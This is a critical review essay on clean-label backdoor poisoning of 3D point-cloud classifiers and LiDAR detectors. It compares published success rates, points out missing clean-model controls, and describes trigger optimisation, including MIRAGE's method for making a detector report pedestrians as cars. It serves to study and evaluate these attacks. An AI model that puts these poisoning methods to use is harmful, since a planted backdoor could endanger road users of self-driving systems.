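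The paper's best evidence of a backdoor is that the attack's success rate rises with the poison rate. If the morphed shapes worked only as adversarial examples, adding more poisoned samples should make little difference. But the trend doesn't show how high the success rate would be with no poison.

*LG-GAN* is a rough substitute for the missing control. Its generator also takes a cloud and a target class and learns to fool a clean PointNet on ModelNet40, but nobody poisons the training data. Tian and colleagues cite it as an example of an attack that transfers poorly between networks. The table compares its success rates with MorphNet's. All the shapes were computed using a clean PointNet.

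| Network under attack | MorphNet, poisoned | LG-GAN, unpoisoned | LG-GAN with Chamfer distance, unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 82.4% | 98.3% | 96.1% |
| PointNet++ | 49.9% | 11.6% | 2.8% |
| DGCNN | 42.4% | 14.5% | 5.8% |

On PointNet, adversarial examples can do as well as MorphNet without any poisoning. However, Zhou and colleagues attacked the same trained network they had used to train their generator. MorphNet's victim trains a new PointNet with the same structure but different weights, so a proper control would probably give a lower rate than 98.3%.

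The results on the other two networks are better evidence for a backdoor. LG-GAN rarely fooled these networks without poisoning, whereas MorphNet's success rates were 28 to 38 points higher than those of the better version of LG-GAN. Poisoning probably accounts for much of that gap. But the gap doesn't isolate the effect of poisoning, because the two generators also differ in design and in how much they distort the shapes.

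Two studies of image classifiers did run the control. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* computes a separate adversarial perturbation for each image and target class. In its control experiment, the attacker poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with false labels. The attacked network was always PreResNet18, but the network used to compute the trigger varied.

| Network used to compute the trigger | Success on a clean model | Success on a poisoned model |
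|---|---|---|
| PreResNet18 | 75.5% | 96.5% |
| ResNet18 | 61.4% | 96.8% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.8% | 84.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.9% | 81.6% |

Without poisoning, the trigger achieved more than three-quarters of its final success rate when both networks had the same structure, and half of that rate with EfficientNet-B0. MorphNet's main result also comes from two networks with the same structure, so a large part of the 82.4% could be an ordinary adversarial effect.

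Yin and colleagues ran their control for an attack closer to MorphNet, because it keeps the labels correct. They trained the generator on a ResNet18 and tested its triggers on other networks, using 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. The triggers succeeded 29.7% of the time on a clean VGG19 and 27.3% on a clean DenseNet-121. After the attacker poisoned 0.4% of the training set, both rates were above 99%. A clean-label attack can therefore plant a real backdoor with a generated trigger. But the control did not include a second, clean ResNet18, where the trigger would be most likely to work without poisoning.

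MorphNet's poisoning probably has a real effect, at least on PointNet++ and DGCNN, but the size of that effect is unknown. The missing experiment is to train another PointNet on clean ModelNet40 from a different random start and test it on the same morphed shapes. Until that is done, the 82.4% rate reflects the combined effect of the poison and the adversarial perturbation, and it would be wrong to compare it with PointCBA's rates as if both measured backdoor strength.

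### Attacking several classes at once

An attacker who wants to choose the target class at test time has to teach the model a separate association between a trigger and each class. The model must be able to tell the triggers apart, and correctly labelled samples make each association harder to learn. Yin and colleagues tried to extend two single-target image attacks, Zeng and colleagues' method and the later COMBAT, by computing a separate trigger for each class. Mean success rates were only 11.1% and 15.3%, respectively, which they attribute partly to the noise patterns for different classes being too similar.

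The number of classes can greatly affect the success rate. The image attack that perturbs each picture separately also has a clean-label version, which pushes every poisoned image towards its own class. With 10% of the images poisoned, it succeeded 92.2% of the time on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, 39.8% on 43 classes of traffic signs and 24.0% on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. MorphNet's decline from 82.4% on 40 classes to 76.7% on 55 is small by comparison, though both figures include an unknown adversarial effect.

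In *STONE*, Shan and colleagues call universal multi-target backdoor attacks on point clouds "entirely unexplored". They use "universal" to mean that the trigger works on any kind of object. They consider such attacks even harder with correct labels, because PointCBA has only modest success and PointCBA-S isn't universal. But Tian and colleagues had reported a clean-label attack on all 40 classes of ModelNet40 in 2021, using shapes of every kind, and *STONE* doesn't cite it.

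The difference in threat models explains only part of this omission. Shan and colleagues limit their claim in places to attackers who know nothing about the victim's network, whereas MorphNet's main result assumes that the victim uses PointNet. But in MorphNet's transfer tests, the attacker trained the generator on PointNet while the victims used PointNet++ and DGCNN. Tian and colleagues had therefore already explored the problem, although without a clean-model control it is unclear how far they had solved it.

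*STONE* avoids the clean-label problem by changing the labels. It uses a sphere in a different position for each target class. With four target classes and 1% of ModelNet40 poisoned (about 98 shapes in total), its mean success rate on PointNet was 94.4%.

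## Does clean-label poisoning work on LiDAR object detectors?

All the attacks described so far target classifiers, which take one isolated shape and return one label. A self-driving car needs an object detector, which finds the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in a scan of a whole street, containing on the order of 100,000 points. Parsons and Li applied clean-label poisoning to detectors in *MIRAGE*, published in June 2026. In their main experiment, they added a ball of points to one car in each of 16 training scans and left all the labels correct. When they then put the same ball on pedestrians and cyclists, the detector detected them as cars 73% of the time.

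However, a ball of randomly placed points gave that result 42% of the time, and either ball made the detector miss almost every pedestrian and cyclist. Some of the effect may therefore come from the added points rather than from anything the detector learned.

### From one shape to a street

A detector outputs a list of boxes. Each box has a class, a confidence score and seven numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*, *d<sub>x</sub>*, *d<sub>y</sub>*, *d<sub>z</sub>*, θ) for its centre, dimensions and heading. Annotators label the training scans by drawing the same kind of box around each object.

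An attacker can therefore falsify a label without changing the class. *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) presents a dirty-label attack on LiDAR detectors in which the attacker deletes or resizes boxes. *Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) presents an attack on image detectors that leaves the annotations unchanged, partly because a person can easily notice when an annotation file lists fewer objects than the picture contains.

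In a clean-label attack on a detector, every box must keep the right class, position, size and heading. This rules out the rotation used in PointCBA, because turning a car by 25° about the vertical axis without changing its box would make the recorded heading wrong by 25°. MIRAGE changes the training data only by adding points to cars, which leaves the boxes correct.

Street scans are also much sparser than clouds sampled from CAD models. PointCBA's trigger sphere had about 30 of a cloud's 1,024 points, or 3%. A distant pedestrian may return only a few points, so a trigger can easily have more points than the person it is attached to.

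Many detectors group the points before analysing them. PointPillars, the main victim in these experiments, divides the ground into small squares and groups the points above each square into a vertical pillar. A small PointNet with max-pooling turns each pillar into one vector, and the rest of the network treats the grid of vectors like an image seen from above. SECOND, the other victim, divides space into small 3D cells called voxels and keeps height information until later in the network. Both detectors apply the same filters everywhere, so a ball produces similar features wherever it stands. PointCBA's sphere lost most of its effect when its position varied, but here the attacker only has to keep the ball in the same place relative to the object.

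A detector's output is also harder to judge as right or wrong. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the predicted and annotated boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. In KITTI, the driving dataset that Parsons and Li use, a detection needs an IoU of at least 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian or cyclist. If a detector placed a 4-metre car box 1 metre too far forward, the two boxes would share 3 metres of a combined 5, giving an IoU of 0.6, and the detection would count as wrong. Average precision combines the share of a detector's boxes that are right with the share of objects it finds, over a range of confidence levels. Its mean over the classes, mAP, replaces clean accuracy.

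### How MIRAGE computes its trigger

Parsons and Li follow Zeng and colleagues' image attack in computing a trigger that already looks like the target class to a surrogate model. Their surrogate is 3DSSD, a detector that works on individual points. They train it on nuScenes, another driving dataset, and then on KITTI scans that contain cars, so that it detects only cars. They chose 3DSSD because sorting points into pillars or voxels interferes with gradients. A point can move a little within its cell, but the input changes abruptly when the point crosses into the next one.

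The trigger starts as 250 points spread at random through a ball with a radius of 1 metre. The search moves these points but keeps their intensities fixed. If δ is the set of trigger points, *x* a scan with at least one car and ⊕ the operation of adding points to a scan, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{den}}\big], \qquad \tilde y = f_{\text{sur}}(x \oplus \delta).$$

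All three terms depend on *ỹ*, the surrogate's set of candidate boxes. Only candidates within a horizontal distance of 1.5 metres from the trigger's centre matter.

- The classification term, 𝓛<sub>cls</sub>, pushes the confidence of the nearest candidate towards 1, so that the surrogate is sure it has found a car.
- The placement term, 𝓛<sub>loc</sub>, pulls the predicted car's centre towards the centre of the trigger.
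- The density term, 𝓛<sub>den</sub>, rewards several candidates close to the trigger, because a single one might disappear after a small change in the scene.

No term rewards a box with the dimensions of a car, so nothing in the objective pushes the points into a car's shape.

The attacker then adds the finished trigger to one car in each of 16 frames (single scans). The training set has 3,260 frames, so the poison rate is 0.5% of frames. The percentage of cars poisoned is lower because many frames contain more than one car. Detectors keep a limited number of points per pillar or voxel, so Parsons and Li insert four slightly shifted copies of each trigger point, or 1,000 points in all.

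The victim is a PointPillars detector pretrained on KITTI and then fine-tuned on the poisoned set for about 40 epochs. Over those epochs, a poisoned car appears about 640 times in roughly 130,000 frame presentations.

By the hard-sample argument, the detector should learn very little from these 640 examples, because it could already detect ordinary cars before fine-tuning and the attacker has added points intended to look even more like a car. As with Zeng and colleagues' trigger, a small effect from the poisoned examples may be enough, but then the trigger might also work on a detector that was not trained on them.

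### Results on PointPillars

For the test, Parsons and Li put the trigger on one pedestrian in each of 100 new frames and on one cyclist in each of 100 others. Two things can go wrong for the detector, and they count them separately. The misclassification success rate (MSR) is the share of triggered objects that the detector misses while also predicting a car within 3 metres of the trigger's centre. A predicted car that overlaps a real one doesn't count. The disappearance rate (DR) is the share that the detector misses without predicting such a car. The total disruption rate is their sum:

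$$\text{TDR} = \text{MSR} + \text{DR}.$$

MSR is the closest equivalent to the attack success rate for classifiers. TDR has no equivalent for classifiers, because a classifier always outputs a label and can't miss the object.

The baseline is a separate detector, trained and tested with a random ball of the same size, number of points and placement. In all results below, a predicted car counts if the detector gives it a confidence of at least 0.1.

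| Detector and ball | Pedestrians turned into cars | Cyclists turned into cars | Mean MSR | Mean DR | Mean TDR | Change in mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, random | 29% | 55% | 42% | 58% | 100% | −7.7 |
| PointPillars, optimised | 63% | 83% | 73% | 26% | 99% | −6.1 |
| SECOND, random | 47% | 66% | 56.5% | 27.5% | 84% | −6.0 |
| SECOND, optimised | 45% | 50% | 47.5% | 27% | 74.5% | −5.3 |

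PointPillars detected far more of the 200 objects as cars with the optimised ball than with the random one. The optimised ball didn't disrupt more objects, because the random ball had already made the detector miss all of them.

The detector's mAP on ordinary scans fell from 63.6 to 57.5. Parsons and Li attribute almost all of this drop to the fine-tuning, since the detector with the random ball lost even more. That comparison doesn't settle the cause, because both detectors trained on poisoned data. Their experiments with other poison rates support the explanation better. At rates from 0.1% to 15% (3 to 489 frames), the loss stayed between about 5 and 9 points. If the poison were responsible, 489 frames should have done much more damage than 3.

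A drop in performance after fine-tuning would not reveal the attack, because fine-tuning on clean data would also cause a drop. But a developer who saw a six-point drop would have good reason to keep the original detector, which has no backdoor.

### How much of this did the detector learn?

The random ball is a useful control, but it can't replace a clean-model control. Parsons and Li report no test of either ball on a detector trained without balls. They also changed the training data and the test trigger together, so their two results cover only two of the six possible combinations.

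| Balls on cars in training | MSR with random ball at test | MSR with optimised ball at test |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | not reported |
| Random | 42% | not reported |
| Optimised | not reported | 73% |

Let *S*(*D*, *v*) be the MSR of a detector trained on data *D* and tested with ball *v*, where *r* stands for random, *o* for optimised and 0 for no balls. The 31-point gap between the two results then has three parts:

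$$S(o,o) - S(r,r) = \big[S(o,o) - S(0,o)\big] - \big[S(r,r) - S(0,r)\big] + \big[S(0,o) - S(0,r)\big].$$

The first bracket is what the detector learned from the optimised poison, and the second is what it learned from the random poison. The third is an ordinary adversarial effect, the advantage the optimised ball would have on any detector, poisoned or not.

The published results are consistent with very different success rates on an unpoisoned detector. Suppose an unpoisoned detector turned 40% of objects into cars with the random ball and 70% with the optimised one. Poisoning would then have added only 2 and 3 points, so the backdoor would account for very little of the effect. If both rates were 5% instead, poisoning would have added 37 and 68 points, and the backdoor would account for most of it. Parsons and Li say the gap between the random and optimised results isolates the contribution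 of optimisation. That is right if the contribution includes optimisation's effect on detectors that never saw the poison, but the gap doesn't show how much the poisoning contributed.

The disappearances are probably due mostly to the extra points. The ball is 2 metres across, so a person 1.7 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide would fit inside it, surrounded by 1,000 points that look nothing like a person. Total disruption was near its maximum across most of the wider experiments and varied far less with the poison rate than MSR did, whereas an effect learned from the poison should be weak at 3 poisoned frames and grow as the attacker adds more. The poison is also unlikely to teach the detector to ignore pedestrians, since it contains only cars with balls, at places where the detector was already unlikely to predict a pedestrian.

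The detector may have missed some of the 200 test objects even without a ball. The rule for choosing them doesn't require that the detector could find them beforehand, and Parsons and Li don't report how many it missed when no ball was present. Pedestrians and cyclists with few points are easy to miss. Running the poisoned detector on the same frames without the balls would show how many misses to subtract from the reported disappearances.

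Cars detected in place of pedestrians are better evidence that the detector learned from the poisoned frames. MSR rose with the poison rate until about 5% to 10% of frames were poisoned, then levelled off, and its highest value was 83%. The poison rate can't affect how an unpoisoned detector reacts to a ball, so the rise, if real, must come from training on the poisoned frames.

But in a separate experiment on the trigger's shape, an optimised ball with the same number of points reached only 61%, although the attacker had poisoned 2% of the frames, four times as many. That is 12 points below 73%, a larger difference than the rise from 73% to 83%. If the other settings were the same, random variation between training runs could explain it. Parsons and Li trained each detector only once, so they can't say how large that variation is. The 83% is also the best result from 360 combinations of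 poison rate, ball size and density, and the highest of many noisy results tends to be too high.

The same shape experiment gives another reason to suspect the extra points. Parsons and Li compared the ball with a box that had the proportions of a car, and they favoured the box by rewarding car-like dimensions in the optimisation. With the same number of points and the same poison rate, the detector misclassified 26% of the objects as cars with the box and 61% with the ball. The box disrupted 44% of the objects and the ball 97%. Parsons and Li argue that the ball works better because its points are packed more densely and overwhelm the detector's features at that spot. A dense cluster could do that to an unpoisoned detector too. Their explanation of why the attack works better on PointPillars than on SECOND also depends on how each network processes a dense cluster, not on poisoning.

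However, optimised points often transfer poorly between networks. For example, LG-GAN's adversarial shapes rarely fooled any classifier except the PointNet they were designed for. MIRAGE's trigger also has to transfer, from 3DSSD to PointPillars, so poisoning may well have contributed to the 73%. The comparison is loose, because a ball of 1,000 points changes a pedestrian much more than LG-GAN's small distortions change a chair.

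To answer the question, Parsons and Li would only have to fine-tune the same PointPillars detector on the same schedule without any balls, then test it with both. Until somebody does this, we can't tell how much of the 73% comes from the poison, the optimisation or the extra points.

### The random ball wins on SECOND

With the random ball, SECOND misclassified 56.5% of objects as cars, compared with 47.5% with the optimised ball. Parsons and Li explain that a dense cluster of random points triggers many low-confidence car predictions. When they counted only car predictions with a confidence of at least 0.5, the rate fell to 8.0% for the random ball and 25.5% for the optimised ball.

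If the two tests are independent samples of 200 objects, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points at the low threshold and 3.6 at the high one. The random ball's 9-point lead could therefore be chance, but the optimised ball's 17.5-point lead probably isn't, at least for these two trained detectors. Optimisation seems to help mainly by raising the detector's confidence in the cars it predicts, which matters because a driving system can ignore low-confidence detections.

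Parsons and Li changed the settings in the attacker's favour, so these results don't show that the attack transfers easily to a new type of detector. They poisoned 326 frames (10%) instead of 16 and used a larger ball with more points. They also counted a car within 5 metres of the trigger instead of 3, which covers 2.8 times the area. They raised the overlap (IoU) needed to count a pedestrian or cyclist as found from 0.5 to 0.6, so more of them counted as missed. Even with these changes, only about a quarter of the objects were detected as cars at the higher confidence threshold.

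The main result, 73% on PointPillars, includes car predictions with a confidence as low as 0.1. A higher threshold moves objects from MSR to DR and leaves their sum almost unchanged, so fewer pedestrians would count as cars and more would count as missed. Missing pedestrians could still be dangerous on a road, but the random ball could already make a detector miss people.

### From a digital ball to a real street

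Parsons and Li have not tested the attack with a physical object, and their digital experiment is easier in several ways than a physical attack would be.

The attack adds the ball's points to a scan and leaves all the other points in place. A real object would block some of the laser beams, leaving a gap in the scan of the car or pedestrian behind it. It would also return fewer points at longer range because the beams spread out in two directions. An object that returned 1,000 points at 10 metres would return about 40 at 50 metres. The digital ball always has 1,000 points, even on a distant cyclist who returns very few. This could make the trigger much stronger at long range than any real object of the same size.

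The attacker in the experiment also had unusually suitable data. Parsons and Li optimised the ball on 600 KITTI frames, including the 16 they poisoned, and trained the surrogate on KITTI cars. An outside attacker would have to optimise the trigger on other streets, and it might not work on the victim's scans, which might come from a different sensor. A test in which the attacker used only nuScenes and the victim used only KITTI would be closer to the attack they describe.

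The effect of the ball's size also needs more study. MSR was low for radii up to 0.9 metres and rose sharply at 1.0 metre, the radius used in the main experiment. It is unclear why an extra 10 centimetres would matter so much, and with one training run per setting, part of the jump could be chance. If the jump is real, a physical trigger would need to match the intended size closely and stay in full view. A slightly smaller or partly hidden ball might still make the detector miss a pedestrian but seldom cause it to report a car.

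All the victim models started from a trained detector, so the experiments don't show what happens when a developer trains one from scratch on the poisoned scans. In the image studies, whether an attack worked sometimes depended on whether the model was trained from scratch. Parsons and Li also make no claim about detectors with very different designs, such as transformers, and discuss defences without testing any.

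### An insider among cooperating vehicles

Only two clean-label backdoors for LiDAR detectors appear to have been published so far. Chen, Du and colleagues presented the earlier one, BadMDA, at the ACM Multimedia conference in October 2025, according to *33rd MM 2025* (2025) in the computer-science bibliography dblp. Parsons and Li claim that the later one, MIRAGE, is the first clean-label attack to turn one class of object into another, and the first LiDAR backdoor whose attacker is neither an insider nor a data supplier.

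BadMDA's attacker is an insider in cooperative perception, in which nearby vehicles share what their sensors detect. Each vehicle usually converts its scan into a map of features and sends it to the others, which combine it with their own. A car can then detect a pedestrian hidden from its own sensors. *CP-Guard+* (2025), which presents a defence for these systems, describes how a malicious participant can mislead the other vehicles by sending altered features. It also assumes that a participant has full access to the shared model.

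BadMDA plants its backdoor during domain adaptation, when a developer adjusts a trained model to new surroundings, such as another city. It is meant to make the shared perception fail as a whole, whereas MIRAGE is meant to replace a pedestrian with a car. Having to keep labels correct may also limit a BadMDA attacker less, because domain adaptation often uses unlabelled scans from the new place, which have no labels to falsify.

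## How much attack success is lost by leaving the labels alone?

Li and colleagues tested the same sphere trigger in PointPBA, which changes the labels, and in PointCBA, which keeps them. Averaged over four networks and three datasets, the attack succeeded 98.8% of the time with changed labels and 58.0% of the time with correct ones.

Success rates from different papers depend on the target class, the poison rate and the definition of success. The most useful comparisons therefore come from groups that tested attacks both with and without changed labels.

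### The same sphere with changed and correct labels

Each cell of this table gives two rates measured by Li and colleagues, the first for changed labels and the second for correct ones.

| Victim's network | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 99.5% / 82.5% | 99.3% / 56.8% | 100% / 48.3% |
| PointNet++ | 97.5% / 53.8% | 98.6% / 66.0% | 99.1% / 48.6% |
| DGCNN | 100% / 46.8% | 100% / 50.9% | 99.5% / 66.6% |
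| PointCNN | 97.8% / 63.4% | 97.0% / 61.2% | 97.5% / 51.4% |

The smallest drop in attack success is 17 percentage points, for PointNet on ModelNet10, and the largest is 53, for DGCNN on the same dataset. The trigger's shape makes little difference to the drop. When Li and colleagues used a cube, a cylinder or a single point as the trigger against PointNet++, the attack succeeded 96.7% to 99.7% of the time with changed labels and 43.8% to 64.3% with correct ones.

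ModelNet10 gives the fairest comparison in the table because the two attackers altered almost the same number of shapes there. The dirty-label attacker altered 5% of the training set, and the clean-label attacker altered half of the target class. On ModelNet10 the target was "table", and half of that class was 4.9% of the training set. On ModelNet40 the target was "toilet", and half of that class was about 172 shapes, or 1.7% of the training set, while the dirty-label attacker altered 492.

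Even that comparison understates the effect of the labels, because PointCBA also rotates its training shapes to compensate for the correct labels. Without the rotation, the sphere's success rate against PointNet++ was 23.8% on ModelNet10 and 19.0% on ShapeNetPart. Keeping the labels correct therefore lowered the success rate by 74 and 80 points, and the optimised rotation recovered about 30 points on each dataset.

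### The same number of poisoned shapes

Wei and colleagues compared several attacks as possible watermarks and altered 1% of the training set for each. On ModelNet40, that is about 98 shapes.

| Dataset | Network | Sphere, labels changed | PointCBA | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeNetPart, 16 classes | PointNet | 100% | 64.8% | 35.2 |
| ShapeNetPart, 16 classes | PointNet++ | 99.5% | 68.6% | 30.9 |
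| PartNet, 24 classes | PointNet | 99.9% | 34.3% | 65.6 |
| PartNet, 24 classes | PointNet++ | 99.6% | 54.0% | 45.6 |
| ModelNet40, 40 classes | PointNet | 99.8% | 31.3% | 68.5 |
| ModelNet40, 40 classes | PointNet++ | 99.5% | 50.9% | 48.6 |

The dirty-label attack of Xiang and colleagues, which also adds a cluster of points, reached success rates of 98.9% and 99.3% on ModelNet40 in the same tests. But false labels don't guarantee such high rates with every trigger. At a 1% poisoning rate, a dirty-label rotation trigger reached only 68.8% on PointNet, and IRBA reached 80.8%. A sphere in a fixed place seems to be an unusually easy trigger to learn, so the loss might be smaller for other triggers because they succeed less often even with false labels.

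Li and colleagues and Wei and colleagues measured quite different success rates for PointCBA. For PointNet on ModelNet40, Li and colleagues measured 56.8% with "toilet" as the target class, while Wei and colleagues measured 31.3% with "keyboard" as the target and fewer poisoned shapes. On ShapeNetPart, Wei and colleagues measured the higher rate, 64.8% for knives compared with 48.3% for lamps. The choice of target class evidently affects the success rate a lot.

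The lower figure may also count some ordinary mistakes as successes. Wei and colleagues define watermark success as the share of verification samples that the model misclassifies, and they may have applied this definition to PointCBA without requiring the model to predict the target class. The PointNet in question got 11.2% of normal test shapes wrong. If such mistakes were counted, the true loss would be larger.

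The loss looks even bigger when measured in poisoned shapes. In *STONE*, Shan and colleagues planted four dirty-label backdoors in one PointNet by altering 0.3% of the training set, which on ModelNet40 is about seven shapes for each target class. Mean success stayed above 50% even in their hardest configurations. PointCBA poisoned about 98 shapes for a single target class and reached 31.3%. These figures come from different papers, but *STONE*'s test was harder in two respects, because the network had to learn four triggers at once and objects already in the target class didn't count toward the success rate.

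### The ceiling on clean-label poison

An attacker who wants a trigger to mean "table", and who can't change labels, has to put it on tables. Wei and colleagues point out that this limits the poison rate. If *D* is the training set, *D<sub>t</sub>* its target-class samples, and *K* the number of equally large classes, then

$$\text{poison rate} \;\le\; \frac{|D_t|}{|D|} = \frac{1}{K}.$$

An attacker who keeps the labels and alters only the target class can poison at most 10% of a balanced dataset with ten classes, or 2.5% of one with 40. A dirty-label attacker has no such limit, because they can relabel any shape as a "table". PointNCBW avoids the limit by altering shapes from the other classes, which make up 97.5% of a balanced dataset with 40 classes.

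The ceiling applies to an attacker who alters existing samples. An attacker who contributes new table samples to a shared collection could exceed it, but doing so would also enlarge the table class.

A clean-label attack can poison no more samples than the target class contains, and class sizes usually vary in real datasets. Li and colleagues used PointCBA to attack PointNet++ with each ModelNet10 class in turn as the target, altering half of that class each time.

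| Target class | Share of training set altered by PointCBA | PointCBA | Same sphere, labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathtub | 1.35% | 23.1% | 96.6% |
| Desk | 2.5% | 48.7% | 97.5% |
| Dresser | 2.5% | 43.5% | 98.5% |
| Nightstand | 2.5% | 59.6% | 97.7% |
| Toilet | 4.3% | 46.2% | 97.0% |
| Table | 4.9% | 53.8% | 97.5% |
| Monitor | 5.8% | 51.2% | 97.7% |
| Bed | 6.45% | 63.0% | 97.2% |
| Sofa | 8.5% | 61.2% | 97.8% |
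| Chair | 11.1% | 64.5% | 95.8% |

Bathtubs make up 2.7% of the training set, so poisoning half of them alters 1.35% of the set, and PointCBA succeeds 23.1% of the time. Chairs make up 22.2%, and poisoning half of them raises the success rate to 64.5%. Across all ten classes, the correlation between class size and PointCBA's success rate is about 0.7. The dirty-label success rates stay within three points of each other across classes.

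Class size isn't the only influence on attack success. Desks, dressers and nightstands are equally common, yet the attack's success rates on them range from 43.5% to 59.6%. Some classes may be easier targets because their features are closer to those of other furniture, or because rotation changes them more.

The ceiling also can't explain most of the loss. With chairs, the clean-label attacker altered 11.1% of the training set, more than twice the usual 5% for PointPBA, and still fell 31 percentage points short of the dirty-label result. Li and colleagues also varied the poison rate with "table" as the target. PointCBA succeeded 53.8% of the time with half of the tables poisoned, and raising the poison rate to 7%, or roughly 70% of the tables, increased its success only to about 54%. Both of their dirty-label attacks stayed above 90% over the range of rates they tested.

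A better explanation is that the network learns less about the trigger from each correctly labelled sample, as expected from the gradient argument. The ceiling makes this worse for small classes, because the attacker can't add extra samples that might compensate.

### More classes, less success

Wei and colleagues also trained PointNets on subsets of ModelNet40 with different numbers of categories. PointCBA's success dropped below 40% with more than 30 categories, while PointNCBW's watermark success rate stayed above 80%.

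They attribute the drop to the ceiling, but their settings suggest another cause. They kept the main experiment's 1% poison rate. In a balanced dataset with *K* classes, 1% of the data is *K*% of the target class, so the attacker altered about 10% of the class with ten classes and 40% with 40. The total number of poisoned shapes also grew, yet PointCBA succeeded less often, and it never reached the ceiling.

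A more likely reason is that the trigger had to work on more kinds of object. With 40 classes, the sphere has to make the model classify lamps, guitars, cars and 36 other kinds of object as keyboards, and the score for "keyboard" has to exceed 39 others each time. Saha and colleagues saw a similar drop with images when the trigger had to work on many classes instead of one. The ceiling would also be an obstacle for an attacker who wants to poison more than 2.5% of a 40-class dataset.

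### How many of PointCBA's successes are free?

Li and colleagues' formula doesn't exclude the target class, so a table with a sphere counts as a successful attack when the model correctly classifies it as "table".

Let *q* be the target class's share of the test set and *A* the success rate on all other objects. If the model classifies every triggered table as "table", the reported rate *S* is

$$S = q + (1-q)A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S - A = q\,(1-A).$$

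Counting test shapes that already belong to the target class inflates the success rate most when the attack is weak. ModelNet10 has 100 tables among its 908 test shapes, so *q* is 11%, slightly above the 9.8% in the training set. Excluding the tables lowers PointCBA's success rate on PointNet++ from 53.8% to 48.1%, but lowers the dirty-label rate only from 97.5% to 97.2%. The gap therefore widens from 43.7 to 49.1 points.

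The best clean-label result, 82.5% on PointNet, would fall to 80.3% after correction. On ModelNet40, where toilets are only 4% of the test shapes, the correction is about 2 points. Bathtubs and chairs still differ after correction, at 18.6% and 60.1%, given 50 bathtubs and 100 chairs in the test set.

These corrections are upper limits, because the evaluation code may have skipped the target class even though the formula includes it. If it did, the published rates need no correction. The dirty-label results clearly don't depend on counting target-class objects as successes, since Shan and colleagues count only objects from other classes and still report success rates of 99.9% to 100% for a single sphere and one target class at a poison rate of 1%.

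Some papers, including *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* (2026), still measure attack success on the whole test set. At success rates above 90% on 40 classes, this adds only a fraction of a percentage point, so it matters much less than it does for PointCBA.

Some of the sphere's success may also come from errors it causes even in an unpoisoned model. The same paper reports results for several backdoor triggers used as ordinary adversarial attacks, without poisoning. The sphere's success rate was 23.66%, compared with 9% to 10% for IRBA and another deformation trigger. The lower rates are about how often such networks misclassify normal ModelNet40 shapes, so the sphere alone may have caused errors in roughly another 14% of cases.

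This result is a reason to be more cautious about a success rate of 50% than about one of 97%, because a few percentage points from the sphere's own effect would make up a larger part of the lower rate and could not account for the higher one. It can't replace the missing clean-model control for PointCBA, because the sphere was at the centre of the unit cube instead of near a corner, and the rate probably counts any wrong answer, not one chosen class.

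### Does PointNCBW close the gap?

PointNCBW keeps every label correct and has a watermark success rate of 82.1% on ModelNet40 with PointNet, compared with 31.3% for PointCBA and 99.8% for the dirty-label sphere. The 82.1% is the share of keyboards that the model no longer recognises when the sphere is present, so any wrong answer counts. The dirty-label sphere, however, is meant to make the model classify objects of other classes as one chosen class.

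For any given object, losing the right answer takes a smaller push than reaching a particular wrong one. If *z<sub>k</sub>* is the model's score for class *k*, *y* the true class and *t* any specific wrong class, then

$$z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k \;\le\; z_y - z_t.$$

The left side is the true class's lead over the next-highest class, and the right side is its lead over class *t*. Suppose the model gives a keyboard a score of 10 for "keyboard", 6 for "laptop" and 1 for "table". A trigger that lowers the keyboard score by more than 4 counts as a success for PointNCBW. A trigger meant to produce "table" has to overcome the difference of 9 between the keyboard and table scores.

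Unlike PointCBA's result, PointNCBW's 82.1% appears to come entirely from the feature alterations, since the rate was zero without them. The effect is real and strong, but it would not help an attacker who wants chairs classified as keyboards.

The difference between 82.1% and 99.8% also doesn't measure how much success a negative trigger loses when the labels stay correct, because Wei and colleagues compare their watermark only with dirty-label attacks that use a positive trigger. To measure that loss, they would need a dirty-label version of their own watermark, for example one that puts the sphere on keyboards and gives them random wrong labels. They could then test both versions on new keyboards.

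What PointNCBW does show is that correct labels need not make a backdoor weak if the attacker accepts a less specific result.

### Why MorphNet and MIRAGE need their own scales

MorphNet's mean success rate of 82.4% looks like the best clean-label result on ModelNet40, but it includes an adversarial effect whose size is unknown because there was no clean-model control. Tian and colleagues also compared MorphNet only with other clean-label attacks. Training the victim model on shapes from the same generator with false labels would show how much success is lost by keeping the labels correct.

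MIRAGE's 73% comes from a different task, in which a detector has to miss a pedestrian or cyclist and report a car nearby. It also lacks a clean-model control.

There is no dirty-label result to compare it with either. Parsons and Li list four earlier dirty-label attacks on LiDAR detection, but these make objects disappear or manipulate their boxes, and none turns one class into another. A direct comparison would be fairly simple to run. The attacker would put the same ball on one pedestrian in each of 16 training frames, change those pedestrians' labels to "car", and fine-tune the same PointPillars detector. Until someone does this, we don't know how much attack success is lost by keeping labels correct for detectors.

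### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Most recent attacks on point-cloud classifiers still change the labels. In *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hide the trigger in small, intricate patches of an object's surface, where people are less likely to notice a change. They relabel the altered shapes as the target class and report success above 96.5% on ModelNet40 and ShapeNetPart at a poison rate of 10%. Their attacker also controls the victim's training, optimising the trigger and the model in turn, and so has much more power than someone who only donates data.

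In *STONE*, Shan and colleagues change the labels, and they also class the 2025 Affinity Backdoor Attack as dirty-label. The attack in *Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, which spreads an object's points more evenly and uses the new arrangement as the trigger, almost certainly changes labels too. It poisons 5% of the training set, or about 492 shapes in ModelNet40, and its target is the dataset's second class. In the usual alphabetical order that is "bathtub", which has only 106 training shapes, too few for a clean-label attack with a positive trigger at that poison rate.

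This check also works for other papers. If the trigger is positive and the attacker only alters existing samples, a poison rate above the target class's share of the data means some labels must be false.

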